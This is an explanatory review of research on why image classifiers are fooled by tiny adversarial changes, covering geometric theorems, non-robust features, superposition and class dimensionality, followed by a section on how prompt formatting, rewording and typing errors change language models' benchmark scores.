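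Mathematicians call the more general phenomenon concentration of measure. If you paint half of a globe red and then widen the red area by a strip one-tenth of the globe's radius, red covers 55% of the surface. On a sphere in 3,072 dimensions, the same strip would leave fewer than one point in seven million unpainted. Of all shapes that cover half the sphere, a half-sphere gains the least area from such a strip, which is an example of an isoperimetric inequality. So if a classifier gives one label to half of the sphere or less, almost every point with that label is a short step from a different label, whatever the shape of the boundary.

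*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) applied this to an artificial task. A network had to tell which of two spheres a point was on. The spheres were in 500 dimensions and had the same centre, with radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network made no mistakes on 20 million random test points. Yet a search along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point. By comparison, the nearest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

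They proved that the average distance to the nearest error on the inner sphere cannot be much more than

Φ⁻¹(accuracy) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is the function from the formula for randomized smoothing and n is the number of dimensions. With 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions, the limit is about 0.10. Doubling that distance would require cutting the error rate from one in a hundred to about one in 600,000. The researchers trained 60 networks of three designs, and the measured distances were all close to this limit.

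The theorem applies only to models that make errors, and on this task a model can avoid them entirely. A simpler network, whose boundary is always an ellipsoid, learned a perfect boundary when trained on 50 million points. When trained on one million, it made no errors on 20 million random test points, even though more than half of the 500 numbers that determine the ellipsoid's shape were wrong.

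Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result that covers even classifiers that never make a mistake on unaltered pictures. It treats a picture as a point in a cube, with every pixel value between 0 and 1, and considers a class whose label covers at most half of the cube. It also assumes that pictures of this class are nowhere more than U times as dense as they would be if they were spread evenly over the cube. At least the following share of them is then either misclassified or within a straight-line distance ε of a different label:

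1 − U × e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

This version uses the corrected exponent from *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026). With U = 1 and ε = 1, the share is 99.3%. A change of length 1 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture alters each value by less than five brightness steps.

### Real pictures are not spread evenly

U = 1 describes random noise, whereas photographs of one kind of object occupy a tiny part of the cube. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured the size of that part by fitting a box around each class of picture. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, the average result corresponds to a volume of about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷, where the whole cube has a volume of 1. U must then be at least 10¹⁰⁶⁷. With U that large, the formula guarantees nothing until the change averages about half the full range of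 every pixel value, which would ruin any picture. At higher resolutions, the classes took up an even smaller share of the cube. These volumes are rough estimates, because the researchers had to create at least 30,000 flipped, rotated or otherwise edited pictures per class to calculate them.

The theorem has other gaps. If the size limit applies to the largest change to any one pixel, the formula stays the same, and at a limit of 8/255 it guarantees nothing even for evenly spread data. Shafahi and colleagues showed that a better proof could not improve the bound much, because some regions already come close to it. The theorem also does not cover a classifier that can answer "don't know", though an attacker could still push pictures into that category. Finally, it counts every change of label as adversarial, even if the correct answer has changed too.

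Gilmer and colleagues found that their limit does not carry over to handwritten digits. They constructed a set of errors that covered 1% of the digits but lay at an average distance of 6.59 from a typical digit. For a real network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance was only 1.3. The geometry of the digits therefore allows a much more robust classifier with the same error rate. The theorems describe a mechanism that could apply to photographs, but they do not prove that every accurate photograph classifier has adversarial examples.

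### Networks with random weights

Other theorems assume random weights rather than random pictures, so they don't depend on how real photographs are distributed. They apply to networks before training, when the weights are still random.

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proved that, before training, the sum of the sizes of the gradient's entries grows with √d in many standard designs, where d is the number of input values. In a single weighted sum, for example, engineers usually give the starting weights a size of about 1/√d, so that scores stay in the same range whatever the size of the picture. The sizes of d such weights add up to about √d. The worst shift still grows with d, but more slowly than Goodfellow and colleagues' formula gives for weights of a fixed size. *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks*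 (2023) found that the Lipschitz constant of random ReLU networks is also at least of order √d, however many layers they have.

Until recently, most proofs that random networks have adversarial examples covered only fully connected networks, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) extended the result to convolutional networks, which are often used to classify images and apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. The proof uses the fact that rotating the input has the same effect as rotating the random weights in the opposite direction, so no orientation is special. Concentration of measure, applied to rotations, then implies that almost every orientation is close to one that gives the other label. The proof shows that a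 nearby adversarial example exists, but not how to find it.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that a single step along the gradient is enough, with a probability of at least 95%. The network they consider has two labels and chooses between them by the sign of its output. With high probability, three things are true of a given picture:

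- The output is no larger than some number a.
- The gradient has a length of at least C.
- Within a distance of 2a/C from the picture, the gradient changes by no more than C/3.

Following the gradient downhill for that distance lowers a positive output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the sign flips. Neither a nor C depends on the size of the picture, because the starting weights are smaller when there are more inputs. The total length of the change is therefore comparable to one ordinary pixel value, even if the picture has 150,528 of them.

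The proof requires a fixed number of layers that do not widen much, and smooth alternatives to the ReLU. It also requires the number of values at each position to grow slowly with the number of positions, whereas a colour photograph always has three values at each position. The most serious limitation is that the proof covers untrained networks, whose labels are arbitrary. Training might preserve the instability, worsen it or remove it. The proofs Daniely mentions for trained networks cover only networks with two layers.

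### Do larger pictures make the problem worse?

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the linear argument is incomplete, because adding more values increases the worst shift but can also increase the score that the shift has to overcome. They trained one linear classifier on 3s and 7s at 28 by 28 pixels and another on the same digits enlarged to 200 by 200, which gives over 50 times as many values. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Making them misclassify 99% of the digits took changes of length 4.6 and 31, which is about 0.16 of the pixel range per pixel in both cases, so the larger images were no easier to attack.

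Whether larger pictures are more vulnerable depends on how the ordinary contributions to the score combine. In the example with 150,528 values, the original picture scored only −2.20, which means its contributions almost entirely cancelled. When contributions cancel like coin tosses, the score grows with √n, where n is the number of values, while the worst shift grows with n, so larger pictures are more vulnerable. If most of the contributions have the same sign, as they can when an enlarged picture repeats its pixels, both grow with n and the attacker gains nothing from the larger size.

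Shafahi and colleagues proved that enlarging images by repeating pixels does not change how vulnerable the best possible classifier is, because the smallest harmful change per pixel stays the same. Adversarially trained networks matched this prediction, but networks with ordinary training became much more vulnerable on enlarged digits. The researchers attributed the difference to weak training. They also found that networks for CIFAR-10 pictures were far easier to fool than networks for digits enlarged to 3,136 values, even though the pictures have almost as many values. The variety of the pictures therefore seems to matter more than the number of values.

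Real photographs gain detail at higher resolution, and here the recent experiments do show an effect of picture size. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank three collections of pictures to four sizes, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 points, and trained 192 networks, each on a single size. The collections were seeds, food, and images from ten AI generators, which the networks had to identify. For the most robust network at each size, the researchers measured the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly. Between the smallest and largest size, the required change fell about sixfold for food and more than twentyfold for the AI images. Forcing a particular wrong label took a larger change, but the extra amount shrank as the pictures grew.

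Squaring makes these falls look larger than they are. For food, the typical change per value fell from about 4.5 brightness steps to 1.9. The simplest geometric argument, in which the total length of the change stays constant, predicts a fall to 0.7. Higher resolution therefore helped the attacker, but less than that argument predicts. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the pictures or the design of the networks.

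### A tilted boundary

Tanay and Griffin also built a task on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. In each picture of 100 by 100 pixels, the left half was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignored the left half and gave equal weight to every pixel on the right. An attacker has to turn the whole right half grey to reach the boundary between the classes, and at that point a person couldn't name the class either. So a linear classifier with thousands of inputs doesn't necessarily have adversarial examples.

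They proposed that the angle of the boundary causes the problem. Data vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Tilting the boundary in a direction with little variation barely changes how the model labels real examples, but it can bring the boundary very close to all of them. Similarly, the lender might give an enormous weight to a figure that is almost identical for every applicant. The figure would rarely affect the outcome, but a tiny change to it would reverse a decision.

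In one calculation, the data have a standard deviation of 1 in the main direction and 0.001 in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2% of the examples, but for an example in the middle of the narrow direction, the distance to the boundary shrinks to about a sixth. The tilt would hardly affect results on ordinary test data, and random noise would seldom point in the direction that most quickly reaches the boundary.

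If this account is right, the training method should matter, and Tanay and Griffin found that it does for linear classifiers. They varied the regularisation, a penalty that discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. With light regularisation, the boundary tilted to fit chance patterns in the training data, and strong adversarial examples appeared. With heavy regularisation, the boundary settled halfway between the average images of the two classes, where the effect is weakest, though such a boundary can also make more errors on unaltered images.

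Their mathematics covers only flat boundaries, so it applies to deep networks only by analogy. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectured that adversarial training works by removing the tilt. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that adversarially trained networks had up to five times fewer linear pieces around a picture than ordinary networks. Adversarially trained networks are therefore more linear as well as more robust, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that too much linearity causes the problem. They could not tell whether having fewer pieces makes a network robust or is a side effect of the training.

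## Does the sensitivity come from what models learn?

High-dimensional geometry explains how a decision boundary can run close to every photograph, but not why training puts it there. Researchers have therefore also studied what networks learn from their training pictures and how they store it.

### Useful patterns that people ignore

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label. Networks use these patterns because training rewards anything that improves prediction. A worst-case change replaces the faint patterns of one class with those of another, and people don't notice because they don't rely on those patterns.

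In their definition, a feature is any function that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. Let y be +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and adjust the feature f so that it averages zero over all pictures. The feature is useful if y × f averages more than zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the most damaging permitted change to every picture. Suppose y × f averages 0.5. If a permitted change can shift f by at most 0.1, the worst-case average is 0.4 and the feature is robust. If it can shift f by 0.8, the average drops to −0.3 and the feature points to the wrong animal. Such a feature is useful but non-robust.

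To test whether such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way. They then altered each training picture slightly so that this network gave it a chosen wrong label, and relabelled the picture to match. The changes were tiny, about two brightness steps per colour value if spread evenly. The wrong labels were random in one version of the experiment and followed a fixed rule in another, where, for example, every bird became a "cat" and every cat a "deer". To a person, all the new labels are wrong. The researchers trained a fresh network on the relabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

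| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with wrong labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule is the harder test, because a network that learned what birds look like would label ordinary birds "cat" and score close to zero. The network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned from the faint alterations, and what it learned must also hold for unaltered photographs. This would explain why one adversarial example often fools several networks, since networks trained on similar pictures would learn similar faint patterns.

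### Objections to the relabelling experiment

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) showed that a small change can also add a weak trace of a robust feature, which might account for part of the 63.3%. With the fixed rule, the robust features point strongly to the wrong label, so this leakage cannot explain the 43.7%, which is therefore the better evidence.

A more basic objection is that the alterations may be unnecessary. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network only until it labelled 63.1% of test pictures correctly, then ran it on the training pictures. He kept only the 18,768 pictures it got wrong, unaltered and with the network's wrong labels. A new network trained on these mistakes scored 49.7% on the ordinary test. Wallace concluded that the labels leak information about the network that produced them, a form of what engineers call distillation.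 The original team replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that this explanation restates their own hypothesis. If a half-trained network calls a horse on grass a "frog" because frogs often appear against green, a second network can learn from that error that green suggests frogs, which is often true.

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes changes to pictures that teach a new network nothing useful. Nakkiran searched for changes of up to 8/255 that fooled one network while ten others, trained from different random starting weights, kept the correct label. The search succeeded on 98.6% of pictures, but the changed pictures fooled a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. When he repeated the fixed-rule experiment with these pictures, the new network scored 2.5% on the ordinary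 test because it had learned to attach the wrong names to the visible content. These adversarial examples exploit quirks of one trained network, which Nakkiran calls bugs.

This answers part of Wallace's objection, because Nakkiran's labels also came from a trained network, yet the new network learned nothing useful from them. However, Nakkiran's version with ordinary PGD gave a weaker result than the original experiment. The new network gave the correct label to 23.7% of ordinary pictures and the shifted label to 40.4%, so how much a network relies on faint patterns over visible ones depends on the set-up.

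Nakkiran also built a task with no non-robust features. The pictures were all black or all white with a little noise, and he gave a tenth of them the wrong label. A simple linear rule withstands changes of nearly half the pixel range, but changes of half a percent of the range could fool a deep network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels. Engstrom and colleagues accepted that bugs exist, and said they had claimed only that removing the bugs would leave the non-robust features behind.

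Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) counted the two kinds of change in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They altered pictures to fool one CIFAR-10 network, then measured how far the same changes moved the outputs of four others, trained identically from different starting weights. They compared this movement with the usual difference between two ordinary pictures of the classes concerned. At a size limit of 1/255, 64.3% of successful changes moved the other networks by less than a tenth of that difference, which marks them as bugs. At 8/255, the standard limit, only 0.2% did. The usual search at that limit therefore almost always alters features that the networks share, even though Nakkiran's results show that bugs exist there too.

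Bugs are also easier to remove. Crawford and colleagues tried sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that keeps the loss low even when the weights shift slightly. At 1/255, it cut the share of bugs from 64.3% to 27.8%. It left the change needed to alter the shared features at about three brightness steps, while adversarial training raised it to about thirteen.

It is less clear that the faint patterns are useful more generally. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) made one collection of pictures containing only robust features and another containing only non-robust ones. They trained networks on each collection by four methods. Three of these use no labels, including one that hides parts of a picture and has the network fill them in. They measured how well a simple classifier could use what each network had learned, compared with what a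 network trained on the full pictures had learned. In the worst of the four methods, the robust features of CIFAR-10 kept 79% of their usefulness and the non-robust ones kept 31%.

Li and colleagues call the non-robust features shortcuts that suit one training method. But they extracted these features from networks trained with labels, and another method might pick up different faint patterns. The patterns may also be more meaningful than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many are entangled with features people recognise, so a faint, noise-like pattern can be a fragment of a meaningful one.

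### More features than dimensions

Another explanation concerns how networks store features. A layer of a network holds a fixed number of values, and researchers think of each feature as a direction in the space of those values. With 20 values, only 20 directions can be at right angles to each other. A network can still store 100 features if their directions overlap, an arrangement researchers call superposition. This works because most features are absent from most pictures, so few overlapping features are present together.

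When features overlap, reading one of them picks up traces of the others:

reading of feature j = its own strength + the sum, over every other feature i, of (strength of i) × (overlap of i with j)

Suppose that feature j overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 other features. A photograph that contains one of the 50 at full strength adds 0.1 to the reading of j, and the network can learn to ignore readings that small. An attacker who raises all 50 by 0.05 adds 50 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.25, because small contributions add up across features inside the network much as they do across pixels in the input.

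In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the idea on toy models. Each model is trained to compress 100 input features into 20 values and then rebuild the original 100. Superposition can be measured exactly in these models. The sum of the squared weights, divided by 20, is roughly the number of features stored per dimension. An attack changes the input by up to a tenth of its usual length to make the rebuilt version as wrong as possible.

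Gorton and Lewis tested whether changing superposition affects robustness, and the reverse. They trained 30 models on data in which each feature was present anywhere from all the time to one time in ten. Rarer features led to more superposition and greater vulnerability, except that vulnerability dipped at one stage, where the features paired off in opposite directions. They also used adversarial training to make models more robust, and these models stored fewer features per dimension. The models were more robust than expected from their level of superposition, so the arrangement of the overlaps seems to matter as well as their number.

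In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) used the same toy models to connect superposition with non-robust features. He made 30 of the 100 features strong and 70 weak, and treated the weak ones as non-robust. Adversarial training dropped exactly those 70 at all four levels of sparsity tested, including two at which ordinary training kept all 100 features. But the design makes this result almost inevitable. At the highest sparsity, a weak feature has a value of about 0.19 when present, while the attacker is allowed to move the input by about 0.95 on average. No model could preserve the weak features under attack, so a model loses little by dropping them.

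### Why the evidence from real networks is weaker

Nobody knows every feature in a real image network, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly in ResNet18, a standard photograph classifier. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rebuild a layer's values from a few entries in a long learned list of features. More superposition should make this harder. They compared an ordinary ResNet18 with versions adversarially trained at three strengths, and allowed the autoencoder 8, 16 or 32 entries at a time. The rebuilding error was smaller for more robust networks.

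Gorton and Lewis tested only one direction. They made ResNet18 more robust and saw the error fall, but they had no way to reduce superposition and see whether robustness rose. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, also notes that the ResNet18 test uses a different measure from the toy models. Gorton and Lewis could think of nothing except less superposition that would lower the error, but another possible explanation is that the network uses fewer features. If a network went from 200 features to 20, all at right angles in both cases, its layers would be easier to rebuild even though its features had never overlapped.

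They also counted how many entries the autoencoder used. In the network's last stage, PGD raised the average from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks work by activating many overlapping features. The one-step attack raised it only to 128.

A different measure gives a different picture of real networks. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also used sparse autoencoders, but they looked at how evenly a layer's activity is shared among the features. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the features' shares, the effective number of features is

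F = e^H, where H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

F is 4 when four features have equal shares, and close to 1 when one feature has nearly all of the share. Dividing F by the number of values in the layer gives the degree of superposition. Adversarial training sometimes increased superposition while also making the network more robust, mainly on simple tasks where the network had spare capacity. It reduced superposition on harder tasks or in smaller networks. The pattern held for several kinds of network, including ResNet18. If robustness can improve while superposition increases, superposition cannot be the only cause of fragility.

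Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, came closer to the missing intervention. They inserted a narrow layer just before the output of image classifiers, with, for example, 20 values to distinguish 100 classes, which forced the classes to overlap. Successful attacks had the structure expected from the overlaps. In their artificial tasks, attacks made on one model fooled another 5% of the time when the two arranged their features differently, and 98% of the time when the arrangements matched. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. However, a narrow layer also limits what the network can store, so the classifier experiment does not isolate the effect of overlap.

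### Classes that take in too much

Salvatore and colleagues studied whole classes instead of features. They considered all possible inputs that a network labels "cat" with at least 90% confidence, and called this set the network's perceptual manifold for cats. To sample it, they started with random coloured noise and followed the gradient until the network reached that confidence, repeating the process from many starting points. For an ordinary network, the samples still look like noise.

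They measured the size of the set by its dimension, in two ways. The participation ratio takes the variance λ of the samples along each of their main directions and computes

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The first method gives 3 for three directions with equal variance. If the variances are 1, 0.1 and 0.1, it gives 1.4, because most of the variation is along one direction. The other method compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In two dimensions, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first in a quarter of cases, but in 20 dimensions this happens about once in a million. With limited samples, this method underestimates high dimensions.

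| CIFAR-10 pictures of one class | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | about 10 | about 20 |
| Inputs an ordinary network is confident about | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Inputs the most robust networks are confident about | about 250 | about 150 |

An ordinary network's "cat" class extends in almost all of the 3,072 possible directions, as measured by the participation ratio. The two figures in the paper's headline comparison, 3,060 and 20, come from different methods. CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions, gave similar results. At full resolution, its classes had a participation ratio above 135,000 out of a possible 150,528, and a caption of random letters produced a class as large as the one for "a photo of a bedroom".

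A simplified calculation connects dimension to fragility. Suppose the class is a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random among pictures with D values between 0 and 1. The average squared distance from a random picture to the ellipsoid is roughly

(D − d)/6 + (√(d/6) − R)²

where R is a kind of average radius, and the second term counts only if √(d/6) is larger than R. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, and it shrinks steadily as d grows. For CIFAR-10 pictures, Salvatore and colleagues put the squared distance at about 500 for a low-dimensional class and about 50 for one that fills all the dimensions. These are distances of about 22 and 7. An attack that changes every value by 8/255 covers only 1.74, so the model gets the trend right but does not explain why changes that small succeed.

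The researchers then compared 18 networks of different robustness. In networks with higher robust accuracy, classes had lower dimension and lay further from the starting noise. Starting from photographs instead of noise gave slightly shorter distances but much the same ranking. In one of the most robust networks, a few classes had participation ratios as low as 80 to 140, and some samples from them were recognisable as a deer, a dog and a horse.

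### Does high dimension cause the fragility?

The correlation does not show which property causes the other, because none of the 18 networks was trained specifically to have low-dimensional classes. Adversarial training could both push the boundary away from photographs and shrink the classes, without either change causing the other.

The sampling method could also produce part of the correlation. If a network is easy to fool, the search stops after altering the noise only slightly. The samples are still almost pure noise, which varies equally in every direction, so the participation ratio is near its maximum. If the network is hard to fool, the search has to change the noise much more, and the samples become more alike. Fragility would therefore raise the measured dimension. A sampler that explored each class thoroughly, independently of the starting noise, would help to rule this out.

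A network's confidence changes continuously with its input, so if its confidence in a class is above 90% for one picture, it is also above 90% for every picture close enough to that one. Strictly speaking, the class therefore has all 3,072 dimensions in both robust and fragile networks. The networks differ in how widely the samples spread in each direction. The human side of the comparison includes only photographs from a collection, but people would call many other pictures cats, including drawings and photographs covered in noise.

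### Do the changes affect people too?

Changes that fool networks can also influence people, although all of this assumes that they don't. In 2018 Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They altered pictures by up to 32 brightness steps, in ways that fooled several networks at once, and showed them to volunteers for less than a tenth of a second. The volunteers had to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The changes shifted their choices towards the intended class, even when the picture showed neither.

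Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues removed the time limit in their 2023 study, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. Volunteers looked at two altered versions of a picture for as long as they liked and chose, for example, which looked more like a cat, though neither showed one. They picked the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than two steps. The effect was slight, whereas such a change can make a network switch its label with high confidence. Forcing a choice reveals influences too weak for people to notice, so the result does not mean that anyone saw a cat.

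This fits the idea that some faint patterns carry real information about a class. Both teams designed their changes against several networks at once, which favours patterns that the networks share, so their results provide little evidence about bugs specific to one network.

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), Zhou and Firestone tested whether people can guess what label a machine gave to a strange picture. In one experiment, volunteers saw patterns that look abstract to people but that a network labels confidently, and chose between the network's label and another one. They picked the network's label about three-quarters of the time, compared with the half expected from guessing. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers disputed the conclusion in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020). They found that agreement with the network varied greatly between pictures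 and depended heavily on the alternatives offered. When the other labels were also plausible, agreement fell to about chance. Someone who picks "baseball" over "giraffe" for a white pattern with red lines may do so only because "giraffe" fits worse.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Non-robust features, superposition and oversized classes could all be part of one process. Photographs contain many faint predictive patterns, a network packs them into too few dimensions, and the resulting classes accept inputs that look nothing like real examples. Comparing adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones cannot separate the three explanations, because they all predict a difference between the networks. The relabelling experiment, which trains a network on mislabelled adversarial examples, cannot fully separate them either. Gorton and Lewis argue that this training works because the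 alterations combine overlapping features that are useful in their own right.

The explanations do lead to different predictions for a network that stores every feature at right angles to the others. If superposition is the main cause, this network should be much harder to fool, even with the same training pictures. If non-robust features are the main cause, it should still be easy to fool, because the faint patterns are still in the pictures and still predict the labels. An experiment to test this would vary the space available for features while holding the data and the accuracy on unaltered pictures constant, and would check that the overlap between features had changed. The result of Bereska and colleagues is evidence against superposition as the full explanation, but their measure is indirect.

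Ilyas and colleagues also ran the opposite test, trying to remove the faint patterns from the pictures. They rebuilt each training picture so that an adversarially trained network responded to it as it did to the original, which should preserve only the features that this network uses. Ordinary training on the rebuilt pictures gave some robustness. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this with the standard 8/255 limit, robust accuracy was only 2.0%, against 61.6% for adversarial training. Most of the successful attacks altered shared features and were not bugs, so the new network had apparently found non-robust features in pictures meant to contain none. This supports the idea that robust and non-robust features are entangled, and shows that filtering the data is not yet a clean test.

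For now, non-robust features are the explanation with the strongest experimental support, because the relabelling experiment changed what real networks learned from and produced the predicted effect. Salvatore and colleagues object that robust networks shrink their classes as a whole rather than merely ignoring particular patterns. A direct test of their view would train a network to keep its classes low-dimensional without showing it any adversarial examples. If its accuracy under strong attacks rose, the size of the classes would be a cause of the fragility. If the classes shrank but the network was as easy to fool as before, their size would be a side effect.

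## Do language models answer differently when a question is reworded or mistyped?

Formatting choices that readers ignore, such as a colon or a dash, a capital or a small letter, can change how accurately a language model answers a question. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the formatting of prompts that contained a few worked examples. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an openly available model, differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. Larger models, more worked examples and training to follow instructions did not remove the sensitivity.

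A format that suited one model also did not reliably suit another, so comparing models in one arbitrary format could favour one of them by luck. Sclar and colleagues therefore proposed testing a sample of plausible formats and reporting the range of scores. Later researchers have asked how much of that range comes from the models and how much from the method used to mark their answers.

### Rigid scoring exaggerates the effect

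Test software often scores multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the tokens "A", "B", "C" and "D" and counting the highest as its answer. For open questions, the software may search the response for a fixed pattern. Both methods can mark a correct answer as wrong if a different prompt leads the model to phrase it differently.

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared this kind of scoring with scoring by a second language model, which receives the question, the correct answer and the response, and judges whether the response means the same as the correct answer. They tested seven models on six sets of questions, each with 12 templates. A template is the fixed text around a question. The templates differed in the wording of the instructions, the labels of the options and the way they asked for a response.

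On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 under rigid scoring ranged from 25% to 90%, depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates was 28 percentage points, compared with half a point when a model judged the answers. Using a model as judge also made the ranking of the four open models more consistent, raising the average correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order every time.

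For mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues got nearly the same stability without a judge by using rules that recognise equivalent expressions. The judge helped less on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the correlation between rankings of the four open models rose from 0.15 to only 0.50.

### Steady averages can hide changing answers

Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers. For each of the six question sets, one model answered 50 questions under all 12 templates. Only 73% of the questions got the same mark, right or wrong, under every template. The share ranged from 52% on GPQA Diamond to 88% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

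On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2 was either right under every template or wrong under every template for 86% of the 50 questions. It answered the other seven correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. Its average score hardly moved, which can happen when some answers change from wrong to right while others change from right to wrong. Hua and colleagues conclude that templates have little effect on correctness. That conclusion is reasonable for someone comparing models, but less so for someone with a single question, such as a patient describing symptoms.

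The 27% of questions with mixed results overstates the risk of a single rewording, because a question counts as mixed even if only one of the 12 templates gives a different result. If exactly one template differs, two templates picked at random will give different results one time in six. If the templates split evenly, two picked at random will differ 55% of the time. Across all the questions, switching from one template to another would therefore change whether the answer is right in between 4.5% and 15% of cases.

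### Typing errors do more damage than rewording

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested a wider range of input changes on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models. Average performance fell by up to about 21%, and a single type of change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. A language model checked 2,400 of the questions most at risk of losing their meaning and found only five that had lost information needed for the answer. In one kind of failure, splitting the words "greater than" obscured the logic of the question.

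The table shows the percentage points of accuracy lost, averaged over six multiple-choice tests. A minus sign means that accuracy rose.

| Input change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors in about half the words | 4.3 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| Common words such as "of" removed | 4.6 | 8.3 | 6.2 |
| Runs of extra spaces | 6.5 | 4.5 | 9.4 |
| Spaces around punctuation | 0.2 | 3.7 | 1.1 |
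| Five quotation marks at each end | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| A persona added to the prompt | 1.0 | 4.0 | 14.8 |
| Sentence structure reworded | 0.4 | 5.7 | −1.8 |
| *Accuracy without changes* | *78.6%* | *74.0%* | *43.5%* |

Rewording lowered the scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and the open models only slightly, which agrees with Hua and colleagues' findings. GPT-5's score fell more, but the size of the drop is highly uncertain. When the researchers resampled the six tests, it ranged from 0.7 to 12.4 points. A language model wrote the rewordings, and Romanou and colleagues point out that it may have made the questions easier by standardising their language. Most of the large drops come from changes that Hua and colleagues did not test, such as typing errors and stray characters.

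Few people mistype half their words, so the first row reflects unusually careless typing. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning and might do better with more.

Strict scoring may also explain part of the drop in scores. The models had to put their choice inside a special tag, and the software read only the text inside it. Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7% when the prompt included worked examples and the question was in quotation marks. Random guessing would score roughly 20 to 25%, so many of the model's responses probably lacked a readable tag. Quotation marks and line breaks also changed the ranking most, so some of the 63% may reflect formatting failures too.

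Small errors in a prompt can make a model much worse at writing computer code. Llama 3.3 70B solved 47.6% of the problems in one programming test, but only 1.8% when the words of the prompt contained errors or odd spaces. Models copied these errors into their code, writing "numbe r" where the program needed "number", so the program could not run even though its logic was often right.

### Separating wording from difficulty

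A model that scores 80% might always fail the same fifth of the questions, or it might fail every question under a fifth of the wordings. Romanou and colleagues distinguish the two by splitting the variance of the results. Each answer counts as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and

total variance = variance of the questions' average scores + average variance within a question

The first term is large when some questions are consistently harder than others. The second is large when the model answers the same question correctly under one input change and incorrectly under another. Both models have a total variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. All of this variance is between questions for the first model, so its prompt sensitivity is zero, while all of it is within questions for the second.

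Variation between versions of the same question made up roughly half of the total variation for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. Harsher changes to the questions would raise these shares. The shares are also upper limits, because the researchers ran each version only once, so the calculation attributes random variation between runs to the change in the prompt. This randomness affects the average losses in the table less, because random changes in both directions largely cancel over thousands of questions.

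To separate the effects of wording from chance, *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) describes asking each question ten times in the same words, and then in 30 different wordings at temperature zero. Comparing the spread of answers in the two sets shows whether wording matters more than chance. If a model refuses to answer, the method leaves its run-to-run variation undefined, because ten refusals would otherwise look like perfect stability.

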